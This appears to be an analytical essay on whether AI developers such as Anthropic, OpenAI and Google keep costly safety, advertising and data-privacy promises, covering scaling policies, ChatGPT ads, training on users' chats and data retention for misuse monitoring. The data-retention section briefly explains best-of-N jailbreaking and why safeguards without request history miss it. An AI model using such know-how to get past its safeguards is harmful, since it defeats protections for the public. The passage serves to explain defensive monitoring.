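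Events in November lend this argument some support. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The main test is whether the pace of progress has doubled. METR, which had seen the unredacted August report, calculated from its figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. With a result that close, a company facing an automatic pause would have been strongly tempted to report that it was still below the threshold. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met on the basis of the models it expected to build. But by then the declaration also required much less of Anthropic than it once would have. It committed the company to security research, closer monitoring and reporting, and did not require it to stop anything.

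Williams and Freund also found that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. So a large part of the retreat happened sixteen months before Anthropic announced it. Williams and Freund fault the company for letting people believe that it would pause no matter what.

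They disliked version 3.0 at first but warmed to it. They think Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway, and that withdrawing a promise openly is better than keeping it only on paper. They still believe the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that the company could have replaced the pause with less demanding promises that it could certainly keep, such as a minimum safety budget or a board vote before each major release.

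In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks how much Anthropic benefited from the trust of people who relied on its old promise, and notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments. For example, an engineer who turned down a better-paid job in 2023 because Anthropic had promised to pause cannot undo that choice. Anthropic may have good reasons for changing its mind, but they don't resolve this complaint.

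There is no clear case of Anthropic releasing a model that its policy forbade at the time. Anthropic kept the promise while doing so was manageable, then withdrew it before it could force a pause. For anyone who relied on the promise, the result is much the same as if Anthropic had broken it.

### OpenAI and Google also loosened their promises

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, which had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Because the amount was fixed, the promise became easier to keep as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, the team would be owed only 2 per cent of it. Yet *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders,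 resigned that month and said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Outsiders learned of this because some insiders who knew how much computing power the team had received talked about it. Outsiders could not have discovered it by using ChatGPT. Leike then joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost a prominent researcher to a rival with a better reputation for safety, which broadly fits Amodei's account of hiring. But OpenAI did not restore the team, and in October 2024 investors valued the company at $157 billion.

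In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy on dangerous models, the Preparedness Framework, to let it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause more demanding than simple permission to match the weakest competitor's safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

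Google made a firmer promise and kept it for longer. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It had other reasons, including missing security certifications, and it might not have won the contract.

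Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. At about the same time, Google DeepMind revised its framework for dangerous models to warn that it might not follow its own measures unless other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all made important safety promises depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI followed in February and April 2025. They may not have copied one another, since all three faced the same competition. But if a respected company can raise standards by example, it can presumably lower them too. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse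 to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like its Risk Reports.

### Sacrifices with and without a promise

AI companies have also delayed products at some cost to their business. Amodei said in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure about the model's safety and did not want to start a race. The delay came shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Amodei thinks it had "real commercial consequences". OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and improving it before release. OpenAI had less to lose by waiting, because no competitor was about to offer anything as good.

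Neither company had publicly promised to wait. Such delays suggest that a company's leaders care about safety, but not that they would keep a safety promise if they stopped caring.

Amodei gave his own list of sacrifices in an October 2026 exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints and summarises. Calvin had named nine things that seemed at odds with Anthropic's warnings about AI, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the new RSP, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Amodei replied that the things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year, at a cost to its business, "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list.

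Many of his examples were not promises that Anthropic had already made, as the table shows.

| Amodei's example | Did Anthropic promise it beforehand? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Yes, in the RSP | Computing power and annoyed customers |
| Delaying Mythos | Yes, when it previewed the models | Part of its lead |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Largely, since it already restricted these uses | A contract and other business |
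| Detailed reports on its models | Partly, in the RSP | Staff time and some useful information for rivals |
| Not selling to companies based in China | No, it announced a new policy | Sales |
| Supporting California's AI safety law and export controls | No | Political goodwill |
| Giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund | Apparently not | Shareholders' money |

The biological safeguards and the Mythos delay are the strongest evidence that Anthropic will keep a costly safety commitment. Both restricted a product that Anthropic could have sold more freely, and both mainly protected people who were not its customers. The safeguards are the better test of whether a commitment will last, because Anthropic has kept paying for them since May 2025, whereas it could meet the Mythos promise in a few months while it still led its rivals.

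Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list were costly, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, including some that the public could not see. Amodei concedes that Anthropic should have handled some of Calvin's examples better, including the draft bill. He defends the new RSP as necessary for flexibility and calls the computing deals ordinary business.

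The two men chose their examples to make opposite points, so we would learn little by counting how many each one gives. Both lists could also be accurate, because Anthropic may spend heavily on safety and give up sales for it while refusing to commit in advance to slowing its most important research.

### Which parts of a slowdown would Anthropic do alone?

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing the development of AI so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. His plan has three steps:

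- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators are the only part of the plan that Anthropic committed to. The limits on speed depend on other companies, and some forms of cooperation between competitors would need government support to be legal. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was therefore proposing a way to avoid the commercial cost of slowing down, and did not offer to have Anthropic bear it.

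Anthropic went further on 30 November, postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial", and more than 100 employees were moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

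News reports differed on what Anthropic had stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general releases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, was delayed until at least January. Delaying pre-training normally delays the release too, but the company can keep selling its existing models.

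Releasing the new model six weeks late might cost Anthropic about $800 million. This rough estimate assumes the model would have raised sales by a tenth above their third-quarter level of $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, depending on how good the model is and what competitors release in the meantime. The company would be giving up a lot of money voluntarily, but six weeks is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain through coordination.

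The RSP's steps for the threshold Anthropic had just declared do not include a delay. So the company slowed down without having promised to, nine months after withdrawing a promise to slow down when necessary. This supports its claim that it takes the risks seriously whatever its policy requires. But Anthropic can stop such voluntary measures without breaking a promise. Amodei calls the company's latest voluntary actions first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time".

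In the same essay, Amodei asks for a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Ortutay quotes his proposal to block models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This closely resembles what Anthropic promised in 2023 to do by itself. Amodei now wants the government to require it of everyone, which would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise. The company has also begun planning for slower development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of research in January 2027.

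Lotz reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. A rival gives up much less by supporting a future law than by delaying its own model, so a matching delay would be far better evidence of a race to the top.

### Did the market punish the reversal?

Anthropic's sales don't show that customers punished it for dropping the promise to pause. It grew quickly throughout 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was 45 per cent higher than in the quarter before. But it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy three days before it lost its Pentagon contract for refusing to change its terms. Millions of people heard about that refusal, while probably very few read the new policy. Total sales can't show whether any customers left over the policy, because others arrived because of the dispute or the better models that followed.

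Even a customer who read the policy and disliked it had few good alternatives, because OpenAI and Google had already made their safeguards depend on what competitors did. If all the leading developers have weakened their promises, a customer may trust each of them less and still have no reason to switch.

The sharpest public criticism came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The non-profit Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The group's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), presented the statement as a challenge ahead of the share offering.

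Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length in public, so "quietly" is unfair to that change. The word more fairly describes the exception that the company broadened in 2024. Zinner also found no announcement on Anthropic's website, separate from the filing for investors, that the company had met its threshold for automated research.

The signers include the economist Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on contracts, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Leaders of groups that want to pause AI development signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting to speed it up. A few signers, such as the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, run other AI companies and may have commercial reasons to criticise Anthropic. The list shows that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who fear AI, but few of the signers are likely to be large customers.

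The offering went ahead on 19 November. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), it raised more than $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering, and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. By the following week, more than 1,000 people had signed the statement.

Broken promises may still have cost Anthropic money. Banks usually collect investors' orders before trading begins, so most buyers had probably decided before they saw the statement. Investors had nine months to take the change to the RSP into account, but no one can observe what they would have paid if Anthropic had kept its promise. If the reversal had reduced the company's value from $1.6 trillion to $1.5 trillion, it would have cost shareholders $100 billion and the offering would still have broken the record.

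The reversal might equally have raised the share price. Shareholders earn money when the company sells its models, and a firm promise to pause would have stopped those earnings under certain conditions. An investor who admired Anthropic's caution could still have paid more for the shares once that risk was gone. A high valuation therefore cannot show whether investors ignored, forgave or welcomed the reversal.

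The share price is just as hard to interpret after the November delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped on the news. Investors learned of the delay, its length and the laws Amodei proposed from one essay on the same day, so their reactions to each are hard to separate. They may have thought that a reputation for caution was worth more than six weeks of sales. They may also have expected a longer delay, or hoped that the proposed laws would slow Anthropic's competitors.

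Recruitment would be a better test than sales or share prices, because job candidates are the people most likely to have read the RSP. Amodei says that many candidates chose Anthropic because of a specific responsible practice. If the promise to pause was one of those practices, the acceptance rate among candidates who care about safety should have fallen after February 2026, relative to the rate among other candidates for similar jobs. Anthropic could check this in its hiring records, but Amodei has given no figures.

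## Do promises about advertising and users' chats last?

Promises about advertising should be among the easiest for users to enforce, because ads appear on the screen. But advertisers may also want to influence the AI's answers, and users can't see what a company does with their chats.

### Why advertising tests an assistant's honesty

Before Google sold any advertising, its founders predicted in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" (Brin and Page, 1998). One of the top results for "cellular phone" on their prototype was a study of how phones distract drivers. Brin and Page thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

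Brin and Page worried most about bias that users would not notice. The search company OpenText reportedly sold places at the top of its results, which caused an uproar, and it soon stopped being a viable search engine. But a search company could slightly raise the rankings of friendly companies' websites and slightly lower those of its competitors. Brin and Page expected the market to tolerate this subtler bias because even experts find search engines hard to evaluate.

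Google started selling search advertisements in 2000 and still became the most popular search engine, so advertising does not always drive users away. It labelled the advertisements and kept them apart from the ordinary results. This separation is harder to judge with an AI assistant, because it usually gives one answer instead of a list of websites. Anthropic gives the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant would look for the likely cause, but having advertisers would also give it a reason to look for something to sell.

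How tempted OpenAI is to break its promises about advertising depends on how advertisers pay. ChatGPT's first advertisers paid by the view, and PPC Land reports that the price of a thousand views fell from $60 to as little as $25 in nine weeks. At $25, each view earns OpenAI 2.5 cents. If ChatGPT takes five answers to settle a question instead of one, it can show five advertisements instead of one and earn 12.5 cents. Advertisers can now pay by the click instead, and OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5. A $3 click earns as much as 120 views at the $25 price, so OpenAI gains far more when users click an advertisement than when they only see it.

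### How advertisements came to ChatGPT

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once seemed to share these concerns. At Harvard in May 2024, he called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as "a last resort", according to The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026). SmarterX quotes him as adding that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company.

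Altman had expressed a preference for keeping ChatGPT free of advertisements but never promised to do so. By December 2024 OpenAI's finance chief was openly discussing them, as eWeek's *OpenAI's CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It 'Last Resort'* (2024) reported. Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot* follows Altman's change of mind through 2025. In March he still disliked advertisements, but suggested charging a fee of about 2 per cent when people bought something they had found with ChatGPT's research tool. Later that year he said he loved the advertisements on Instagram.

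OpenAI needed the money from advertising. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites internal documents projecting that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. More than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, according to The Decoder, and answering their questions uses a lot of computing power.

OpenAI announced its plans for advertising on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised that advertisements would not influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data, and that it would always offer a way to avoid advertisements. It also said it put users' trust ahead of revenue. On 9 February, OpenAI began testing advertisements with adults in the United States on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan.

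OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. By the end of August it was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October it had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

### Which limits has OpenAI kept?

OpenAI has kept its main promises as far as anyone outside the company can tell, but it has changed many of the details.

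| What OpenAI said in January or February | Position by autumn 2026 | Can a user check? |
|---|---|---|
| Plus, Pro and Business plans will have no advertisements | Unchanged | Yes |
| Advertisements will start at the bottom of answers | It is also testing them while ChatGPT creates an image | Yes |
| Only people who have logged in will see the test | People who have not logged in have seen them since April | Yes |
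| The advertisement most relevant to the chat comes first | An auction weighs relevance and bids | No |
| Advertisers cannot see chats | Unchanged, but they may send OpenAI data on users' purchases | No |
| Advertisements do not influence answers | Unchanged | Only by testing many answers |

OpenAI had presented the placement and audience of its ads as starting points, so changing them broke no promise. Schoon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that the newest format shows pictures of products while people wait for ChatGPT to finish an image. Users can see this change for themselves and decide whether they mind.

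Users can't see how OpenAI chooses the ads they are shown. In February, the company said it would pick the ad most relevant to the chat (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It now runs a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the usual form of such an auction, the company multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. For example, a $3 bid with a relevance of 0.8 scores 2.4 and beats a $5 bid with a relevance of 0.4, which scores 2. The winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score, which here is $2.50. But if the less relevant advertiser bids $7, it scores 2.8 and wins. OpenAI's software also analyzes what a user wants over several messages before the auction, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

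OpenAI's privacy promise has stayed the same, but more data about its users has begun to move between companies. In April OpenAI changed its US privacy policy to say that advertisers may tell it what users have bought, which helps it measure whether advertisements work. PPC Land points out that this is consistent with the wording of the January promises, which covered only what OpenAI gives to advertisers. According to The Decoder, *Wired* found in May that OpenAI had turned on marketing tracking in two free accounts but not in paying users' accounts. OpenAI uses this tracking to advertise its own products on other companies' sites.

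Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI that February, had predicted such steps. In the *New York Times*, she compared OpenAI's plans to Facebook's early decisions about advertising. Like Facebook, OpenAI has made gradual changes, but so far it has not broken a promise as Facebook did in its use of the Like button.

The pressure on OpenAI's remaining limits could grow. PPC Land reports an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026. If revenue never exceeded the August rate before then, OpenAI had earned less than $600 million by the end of August. To reach the target, it would then have needed more than $450 million a month from September to December, over five times the August rate. OpenAI also plans to let businesses reach users in "more native ways". The Next Web (2026) warns that conversational advertisements could blur the line between an advertiser's message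 and an ordinary answer.

OpenAI said in March that its advertising test had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it did not explain what it measured, and six weeks is a short test. Still, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February and 1.2 billion in October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so advertisements have not driven away enough people to stop its growth.

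### Anthropic's pledge

Five days before advertisements appeared in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised that Claude would have none. It ruled out sponsored links, answers influenced by advertisers, and unrequested product placements. It announced the pledge with a Super Bowl campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026). In the commercials, people ask an AI for personal advice and it breaks off to sell them something. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the slogan, "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude," and lists the commercials' titles as "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation".

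The films were unfair to OpenAI in one respect. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them separate from answers, unlike those in the films. Altman called the campaign dishonest and said that OpenAI wanted to serve the many people who could not afford a subscription. Anthropic was more careful in its written pledge, where it accepted that other AI companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions" and that some advertising would do less harm. But it argued that even separate, labelled advertisements give a company an incentive to keep people talking, and that advertising tends to spread once a company relies on the income.

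Anthropic's pledge does not rule out a reversal. If the company needs to "revisit this approach", it promises to be open about its reasons.

The pledge also does not rule out commissions on sales made through Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to make purchases and bookings for people who ask it to. A commission like the one Altman suggested in 2025 would give the company a reason to prefer answers that end in a sale, even if it showed no advertisements.

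Anthropic's largest rivals have not matched its pledge against advertising. OpenAI has expanded its advertising, Google is testing advertisements in its AI search, and Microsoft had put them in its Copilot assistant before OpenAI began. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, began testing sponsored questions beneath its answers in November 2024 but stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Perplexity was phasing out advertisements because they could make users doubt its answers. Perplexity started withdrawing from advertising before Anthropic made its pledge, so Anthropic's example can't have been the original cause.

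### What does the pledge cost?

How much a company gives up by refusing advertisements depends mainly on how many people use its product without paying. Anthropic earns most of its money from paying customers. In the first half of 2026, about 80 per cent of its revenue came from usage charges, paid mostly by businesses and developers, and 20 per cent from subscriptions, which include plans for companies. These figures come from its prospectus, as summarised by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). The prospectus does not give the number of Claude users.

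By a rough estimate, advertisements in Claude would add about 0.15 per cent to Anthropic's sales. ChatGPT's advertisements were earning about $1 a year for each weekly user in August. Judging by the Chinese app ranking from November, Claude has about 8 per cent as many users as ChatGPT, or roughly 100 million. At the same rate per user, advertisements would earn Anthropic about $100 million a year. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year.

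The cost could rise a lot if advertising in AI assistants matures. Meta earned about $115 billion from advertising in 2021, or roughly $32 for each of the about 3.6 billion people who used its apps monthly. At that rate, 100 million Claude users would bring in $3.2 billion a year, nearly 5 per cent of Anthropic's current sales.

| Company | Position on advertisements | Likely cost of refusing them |
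|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shows them on the free and Go plans | At least $1 billion a year, with a reported target of $11 billion in later years |
| Anthropic | Shows none, but may "revisit" the policy | Perhaps $100 million a year at ChatGPT's August rate |
| Perplexity | Was phasing them out in February 2026 | Small, since they had never earned it much |

Ten months after the pledge, Claude still has no advertisements. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign in the October prospectus that Anthropic plans any. The pledge is costly in that Anthropic gives up some revenue by keeping it, but it may well earn more than it costs. Claude climbed the app rankings after the Super Bowl campaign, and the pledge gives people a reason to choose Claude that OpenAI can't match without losing its own advertising income. In Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane's model,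 a company likewise profits from protecting its users' data as long as its rival doesn't.

The pledge would be a much better test of Anthropic's character if the company depended on free users. Anthropic counts the computing power they use as a marketing expense, because free access introduces Claude to people who may later persuade their employers to buy it. Anthropic spent $3.8 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2026, though this also includes staff, fees to partners and its own advertising. If free access became too expensive, Anthropic could limit it before turning to advertisements. OpenAI would risk losing far more free users if it did the same.

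### Training on users' chats

Anthropic has already gone back on a different commitment to its users. When it released its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in June 2024, it said it did not train its models on users' data without their explicit permission. In August 2025, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would train on the chats and coding sessions of people with free and individual paid accounts unless they opted out.

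Existing users had several weeks to choose. They saw a notice with a large button to accept the new terms and a smaller switch to allow training on their chats, which Anthropic had already turned on. Anyone who pressed the button without touching the switch gave permission. Anthropic could therefore say that it still asked, but this is a weak form of explicit permission because people often leave defaults alone, as the early Facebook users did with their privacy settings.

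Anthropic also keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, compared with 30 days if the user refuses. The change covered only new chats and old ones that a user resumed. People can turn training off later, but Anthropic can't take their chats out of a model it has already trained.

Anthropic argued that real conversations would help it make better models and detect misuse more accurately, so some of the benefit might go to safety. It also had a competitive reason, because OpenAI already trained on consumers' chats by default and a developer that refused to do so gave up useful examples of how people work with an AI. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what those examples are worth, but they may well be worth more to it than the advertising income it gives up, in which case it kept the promise that cost it less.

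The new terms did not apply to business customers. A large company can have its lawyers read the contract and take millions of dollars elsewhere, while an individual subscriber can do little more than cancel. Few seem to have done so. Anthropic earned $3.2 billion from subscriptions in the first half of 2026, four times as much as in all of 2025. Some of this growth came from business plans, and better models attracted new subscribers, so the figures can't show how many people left over the change, but it did not stop the business from growing.

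Anthropic's case against advertising makes its use of chats for training harder to justify. The pledge describes many conversations with Claude as sensitive or deeply personal, like those with a trusted adviser. Someone who speaks openly to an adviser might object as much to the adviser keeping notes for five years to train others as to an advertisement.

### When the company that holds the chats goes bankrupt

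A promise about data can outlast the company that made it. Character.AI, an AI companion service once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Its users' chats then became part of the assets it could sell.

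Attorneys general from 42 states asked the court to block Character.AI's sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a bidder won the platform at auction for more than $32 million. Under the terms the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and the buyer will receive users' data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The court still has to approve the sale.

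The bankruptcy is close to the extreme case Klein and Leffler described, in which a seller has no future business to lose. Character.AI's managers have little reason to protect its reputation, and its creditors want as much money as possible for what is left. But the buyer plans to run the service, so unlike a company that bought only the data, it would lose customers if it misused their chats. That gives adult users some protection, though only while the new owner cares more about keeping them than about exploiting their chats.

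After Toysmart's bankruptcy, Congress restricted sales of personal data by bankrupt companies. If a company's privacy policy forbids transferring the data, the court must normally have an independent official examine how a sale would affect customers before approving it. But many privacy policies expressly allow the company to pass data to a buyer, and people who accepted such a policy have a weaker claim that the sale breaks a promise.

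### Does it help that users can check?

Users can check some of these promises far more easily than safety promises. The most visible are Anthropic's pledge to carry no advertisements and OpenAI's pledge to keep them out of its Plus plan, and both companies have kept them so far. Outsiders could also test whether advertisements influence ChatGPT's answers. Free users can turn advertisements off in return for fewer messages, so a researcher could ask the same questions from accounts with and without them and compare the products ChatGPT recommends.

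The subtler the influence, the more answers the researcher would need to collect. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a certain running shoe in 20 per cent of its answers to people who see no advertisements. If advertising raised this to 40 per cent, the researcher would need about 80 answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If advertising raised it only to 22 per cent, the researcher would need about 6,500 from each for the same chance. The test would also miss any bias that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone. Brin and Page's distinction between blatant and subtle bias therefore still matters, although a well-funded auditor could now detect quite small effects.

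Promises about chats are nearly as hard to check as safety promises. Users can see whether the setting that allows training on their chats is off, but not whether the company follows it.

It is too early to say that the easily checked promises last longer. Anthropic's pledge on advertising is ten months old, while its promise to pause lasted 29 months before the company withdrew it. Its policy of not training on consumers' chats by default lasted about two years from Claude's public launch. Anthropic ended that policy even though the change was easy to notice, since the company announced it to every user.

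## What happens when customers' wishes conflict with safety?

Customers can object to a safeguard as well as to a broken promise. In June 2026 Anthropic began storing its business customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse. Many of those customers had agreements that Anthropic would store nothing. They complained, OpenAI offered them an alternative, and within three months Anthropic had changed its policy.

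### Why Anthropic wanted to keep conversations

Banks, hospitals and law firms often buy AI services under zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of their prompts and outputs. The provider's software can still check each request for signs of misuse as it arrives, but it can't review earlier ones.

On 9 June Anthropic made its Mythos-class models an exception to these agreements. These models included Mythos 5, available only to invited organisations, and Fable 5, which has the same underlying model with more safeguards and went on general sale. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times. If each version has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who tries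 300 versions has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Safeguards that keep no record of earlier requests can't detect that one person is sending all 300.

The stored data could also protect customers. Criminals sometimes steal a company's login details for an AI service and use the service to attack that company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's report of that month, notes that Anthropic had seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests.

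A small group of approved reviewers at Anthropic could open a conversation only if the company's software had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to in writing. A tamper-proof log recorded each time they looked. Anthropic normally deleted everything after 30 days. But it could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, and it decided for itself what to flag.

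### Businesses object

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned clients that using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would void a zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Customers could keep their old terms for Anthropic's other models, so they lost no protection for existing work, but they had to accept data storage to use the best model.

Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 a day after the launch. Microsoft worried that confidential information might reach a rival if Anthropic's software flagged it and a reviewer looked at it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), a consultant whose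 firm works closely with Anthropic says many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule.

Nobody has published an estimate of the sales Anthropic lost. Among customers of Ramp, a company that issues business credit cards, Fable 5 accounted for 8 per cent of spending on Anthropic's models in July, compared with 28 per cent for the older Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, Willison (2026) thinks this supports the idea that Fable's high price put customers off. The retention rule may have put off others, but these figures don't distinguish between the two effects. Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. A bank that refused Fable 5 could keep using Opus with zero retention, so Anthropic may have kept many of the customers that turned down the upgrade.

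Anthropic at first accepted this cost. In its August risk report, it predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", particularly if competitors did not follow, but still called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quoted the passage the following week in a report on OpenAI, which had declined to follow.

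### OpenAI's offer

On 19 August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) also previews Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests. The conversations stay on computers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. If the system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI learns only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff see the conversation only if the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal a decision.

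OpenAI's guarantee has exceptions. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers after written notice. Its staff can then read conversations that its software has flagged, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic had imposed a similar condition on everyone who used its top models, while OpenAI kept the option of imposing it on selected customers.

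The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reports that a day after OpenAI's post, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm press reports that the company was preparing a comparable system. Anthropic had been working on it with more than 100 customers, so the work must have begun before OpenAI made its offer. Still, the offer gave those customers an alternative, and Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to hurry.

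### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated software scans a rolling window of this material for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details or attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons. When it finds something, it alerts the customer, whose own staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees do not have to review anything.

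Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. They also have to find people to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

Anthropic released EFS to customers on 23 November, the same day that Bonifacic (2026) reported the change in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The release is a public beta, a version that customers can use while the company is still finishing it. Each alert contains neither prompts nor answers, so the customer's security team has to look up the conversations in its own storage (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). For customers who buy Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or the version that Google manages, the cloud provider runs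 the monitoring.

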